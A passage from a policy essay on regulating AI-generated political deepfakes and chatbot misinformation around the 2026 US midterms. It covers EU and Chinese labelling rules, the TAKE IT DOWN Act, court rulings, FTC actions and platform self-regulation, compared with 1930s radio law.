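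This spending is a poor measure of deception, because an AI-made advertisement can be honest or an obvious cartoon. One example in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) shows a candidate for governor of Florida hosting a party where Iranian leaders attack a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers would mistake it for news footage. Another shows Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and some viewers may have believed it.

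Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often depicted in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. But they might have lost by more without the advertisements. To test this, researchers would need to compare voters who saw different numbers of deepfakes for reasons unrelated to politics, as Wang did for Coughlin's broadcasts by using hills that blocked the signal. The election results do show that AI advertisements don't guarantee a party victory.

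Deepfakes may also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings, a worry Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Such a drop in trust would not show up in any one candidate's vote.

### When the model itself is wrong

Most rules on AI-made content deal with deliberate fakes, but chatbots can also give false information unintentionally. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that most answers were right 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and that the chatbots were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A person who gets the wrong date from a chatbot may lose their vote. Labelling the answer as AI-made doesn't help, because the person already knows that it came from an AI.

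Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, tested them in 2026 on claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, they consistently disputed the claims, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

People harmed by a chatbot's mistake can sue its developer, but they have had little success so far. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state judge ruled for the company, partly because it had warned users that the chatbot could be wrong.

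Errors and deliberate falsehoods become harder to separate when campaigns try to influence what models write. Xinhua reports that consultants now advise candidates on which sources chatbots cite and how to shape the answers. When a chatbot repeats a slanted source as a result, its error is one that someone planned.

### Labels and hidden marks

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. It also requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to tell viewers that it is artificial. This disclosure duty also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, as Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which may include a large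 share of the people who post on social media.

Before the 2024 election, Reason magazine argued that compulsory labels could be applied to photographs with ordinary filters and make people distrust everything. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines partly address this objection by exempting cropping, colour adjustment and other standard edits.

The European Union regulates the platforms that spread AI-made content under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Act lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do this, but doesn't require any particular method.

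Officials can easily check whether a provider is embedding marks by generating a picture and inspecting the file. When Rijsbosch and colleagues did this with ten popular tools, 15 of the 17 files carried a mark. Catching someone who posts a deepfake without a label is harder, since somebody has to recognise it as one. Three researchers who knew such material well checked 500 posts by hand but could not decide about 14 of them. They also found no clear signs of AI in a few posts that the platforms had labelled.

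Platforms could do much of this checking by looking for the marks, but they often don't. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their files to all four platforms, and a day later only 36 of 59 uploads had a label. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, and X labelled 7 of 17. The platforms' processing also seemed to discard most of the marks, so anyone who downloaded a post and shared it elsewhere would pass on less evidence of where it came from. Of the 43 deepfakes found in searches on tense subjects, 14 had a platform's label.

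None of this proves that anyone broke the law. National authorities can fine companies that breach Article 50, but AI services already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so enforcement has barely begun. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges and its openness about data and advertising.

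China's labelling rules require AI services to add both a visible and a hidden label to what they generate, and users to declare AI-made content when they post it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be AI-made. The regulator can therefore act against a platform, which it knows and already supervises, without finding whoever made the fake.

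Labeling duties mostly bind companies that are willing to cooperate. A large provider is easy to identify, has customers in Europe and wants to avoid fines, so it will mark everything its users make, including holiday pictures and honest advertisements. Someone who wants to deceive the public has a reason to avoid the mark, and someone running an open-weights model at home has no provider to add it. The rule therefore works best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. The audit fits this pattern, since deepfakes whose captions used words such as "madewithai" were much more likely to have a label than those about war or elections.

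As labels become common, viewers may start to treat an unlabelled video as genuine. Earlier experiments reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes and less likely to believe true claims that carry an AI label. Other experiments found that labels help people recognise AI-made content and resist misinformation. Labels probably do more good than harm for content that misleads by accident, like a joke that loses its context, but they are weak protection against planned deception.

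### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the consent of the person shown. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a request, and must remove copies too, according to Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026), which reprints FTC advice. If it doesn't, the victim can report it to the FTC. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the requirement took effect.

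This law is easier to enforce than a labelling rule because victims recognise themselves and have a strong reason to complain. It covers real photographs as well as fakes, so the test is whether the person agreed, and nobody has to decide whether the image is real.

The method gets riskier as lawmakers extend it to other subjects. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, a Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would create a way to report AI deepfakes for removal, although a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns. Politicians would have a motive to report parodies, much as Shuler's targets had a motive to complain about him. Most platforms will probably remove whatever someone reports, because they risk a penalty for keeping an unlawful video and lose very little by removing a lawful one.

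Minnesota went further and banned the technology for making such images. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in July 2026. Techdirt, a technology news site, called the law badly drafted and far too broad, although it had no sympathy for xAI. Grok had become notorious around the start of the year for undressing people in photographs, some of them children. Techdirt reported that police have arrested several people who used Grok to make illegal images, and that victims are suing xAI, which has in turn sued one of its own users. Courts will have to decide how much blame belongs to the company that runs the tool.

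### Election deepfakes in court

The United States has no federal law on AI in political advertising. By March 2026, 28 states had passed their own laws, most of which require a disclosure rather than a ban, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Whoever makes or pays for the advertisement is usually responsible for the disclosure, and the opponent is the person most likely to notice a breach. Franz and Ridout (2026) found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* that many AI-made advertisements carried no disclosure because state laws differ.

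Courts have been hostile to the stricter laws. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an imitation of her voice, and California responded with two laws on deceptive election content. One banned distributing such content near an election and allowed parodies only with a label in type as large as any other text on the screen, which would have filled the picture in Kohls's video. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both, the first under the First Amendment and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

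Mendez's first ruling follows from *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Four of the six justices in the majority reasoned that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. They distinguished that law from laws against fraud, defamation and perjury, where the lie causes a particular harm. A government defending a law against deceptive political videos has to show a harm of that kind, and it is hard to prove that a candidate lost votes because of a video.

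Radio law still protects political candidates who make deepfakes. If a candidate for Congress sent a television station a fake video of an opponent, the station would have to show it uncut because the law bans stations from censoring candidates. The station could refuse the same video from an outside group.

### Fraud and false advertising

Fraud laws apply to the person who deceives, whatever tool they use. Using a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money is a crime under the same federal statutes that covered a forged letter or a false broadcast. Losing money alerts victims to the fraud, though usually too late. Investigators can often trace the payment, but the criminal may be abroad.

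The FTC has used its old power over deceptive advertising against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its product matched a human lawyer unless it had evidence. In the same round of cases, the FTC accused Rytr, a writing service, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake reviews. The agency set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, so it is less certain that a company is responsible for lies its customers might tell with its product.

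The FTC also has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the rule to deal with platforms whose advertising systems may help impersonators find victims. Such an update would differ from the 1938 law, which exempted radio stations that named the advertiser.

### Developers and platforms as gatekeepers

AI developers and social media companies can refuse content without a court's permission, as station owners did when they dropped Coughlin. Developers publish usage policies, train models to refuse certain requests and close the accounts of people who break the rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fake news stories attributed to them. Legitimate news outlets had published some of the stories before OpenAI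 acted. The leading developers also set up election "war rooms" before the midterms, according to *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026).

Popular chatbots have uneven safeguards. The Brennan Center found that they would still make fake images to support false claims about the election, and that most could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, even their own.

When Donald Flamm reviewed Coughlin's speech at WMCA, he knew who would speak, when, and on which station. No company today knows that much about a piece of AI-made content. An AI developer sees what a user asks for but usually not where the result ends up, while a platform normally sees a post only after it is public and often can't tell how someone made it.

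Broadcasters in 1939 also agreed on one rule, which anyone could check by finding out whether a station had sold the time. The platforms' rules differ from one another. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, TikTok requires people to label realistic AI-made content, Instagram requires the same for video and audio but not for pictures, and X allows labels but doesn't require them. Someone turned away by one company can try another, as Coughlin did in Worcester, and has many more places to try than he did.

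Commercial self-restraint helped to remove one famous speaker from the radio, but it is a weaker safeguard now because the incentives have changed. American platforms have no licences to renew, and the law that defeated California's removal rule protects them from most lawsuits over users' posts. Broadcasters gave up the income from paid controversial broadcasts in 1939, whereas the companies that carried AI-made political advertisements in 2026 shared $187 million.

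### Which radio rules still fit

Advertising and fraud law carries over best to AI-made content. It doesn't depend on licensing or a shortage of frequencies, and courts have long accepted it under the First Amendment. It applies to a particular person's particular claim, and the government has to prove its case. That protects honest critics of the powerful much better than the burden of proof that Shuler faced.

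Fraud law has the same limits with AI as it did with radio. FTC cases can drag on for years, as the one over liver pills did, while a scam that uses AI can reach its victims in an afternoon. Investigators also need a payment to trace, as they had in Norman Baker's mail fraud case. A foreign government that invents reporters isn't asking for money, nor is a campaign that fakes a card reading "Celebrate 9/11" in front of an opponent. Defamation suits may help the opponent, though rarely before election day.

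Rules like the fairness doctrine are the least suited to AI. They were designed for a small number of channels, each with an audience that would still be listening when the reply came. A chatbot talks to each person separately, so regulators have no common broadcast to monitor and other people don't know which claims to answer. If the law required chatbots to present both sides, somebody would have to check millions of private conversations, and American courts would probably strike the requirement down, as they did Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers. The experiments with debaters also suggest that equal time would not be enough, because the chatbots won by producing more claims than a person could answer.
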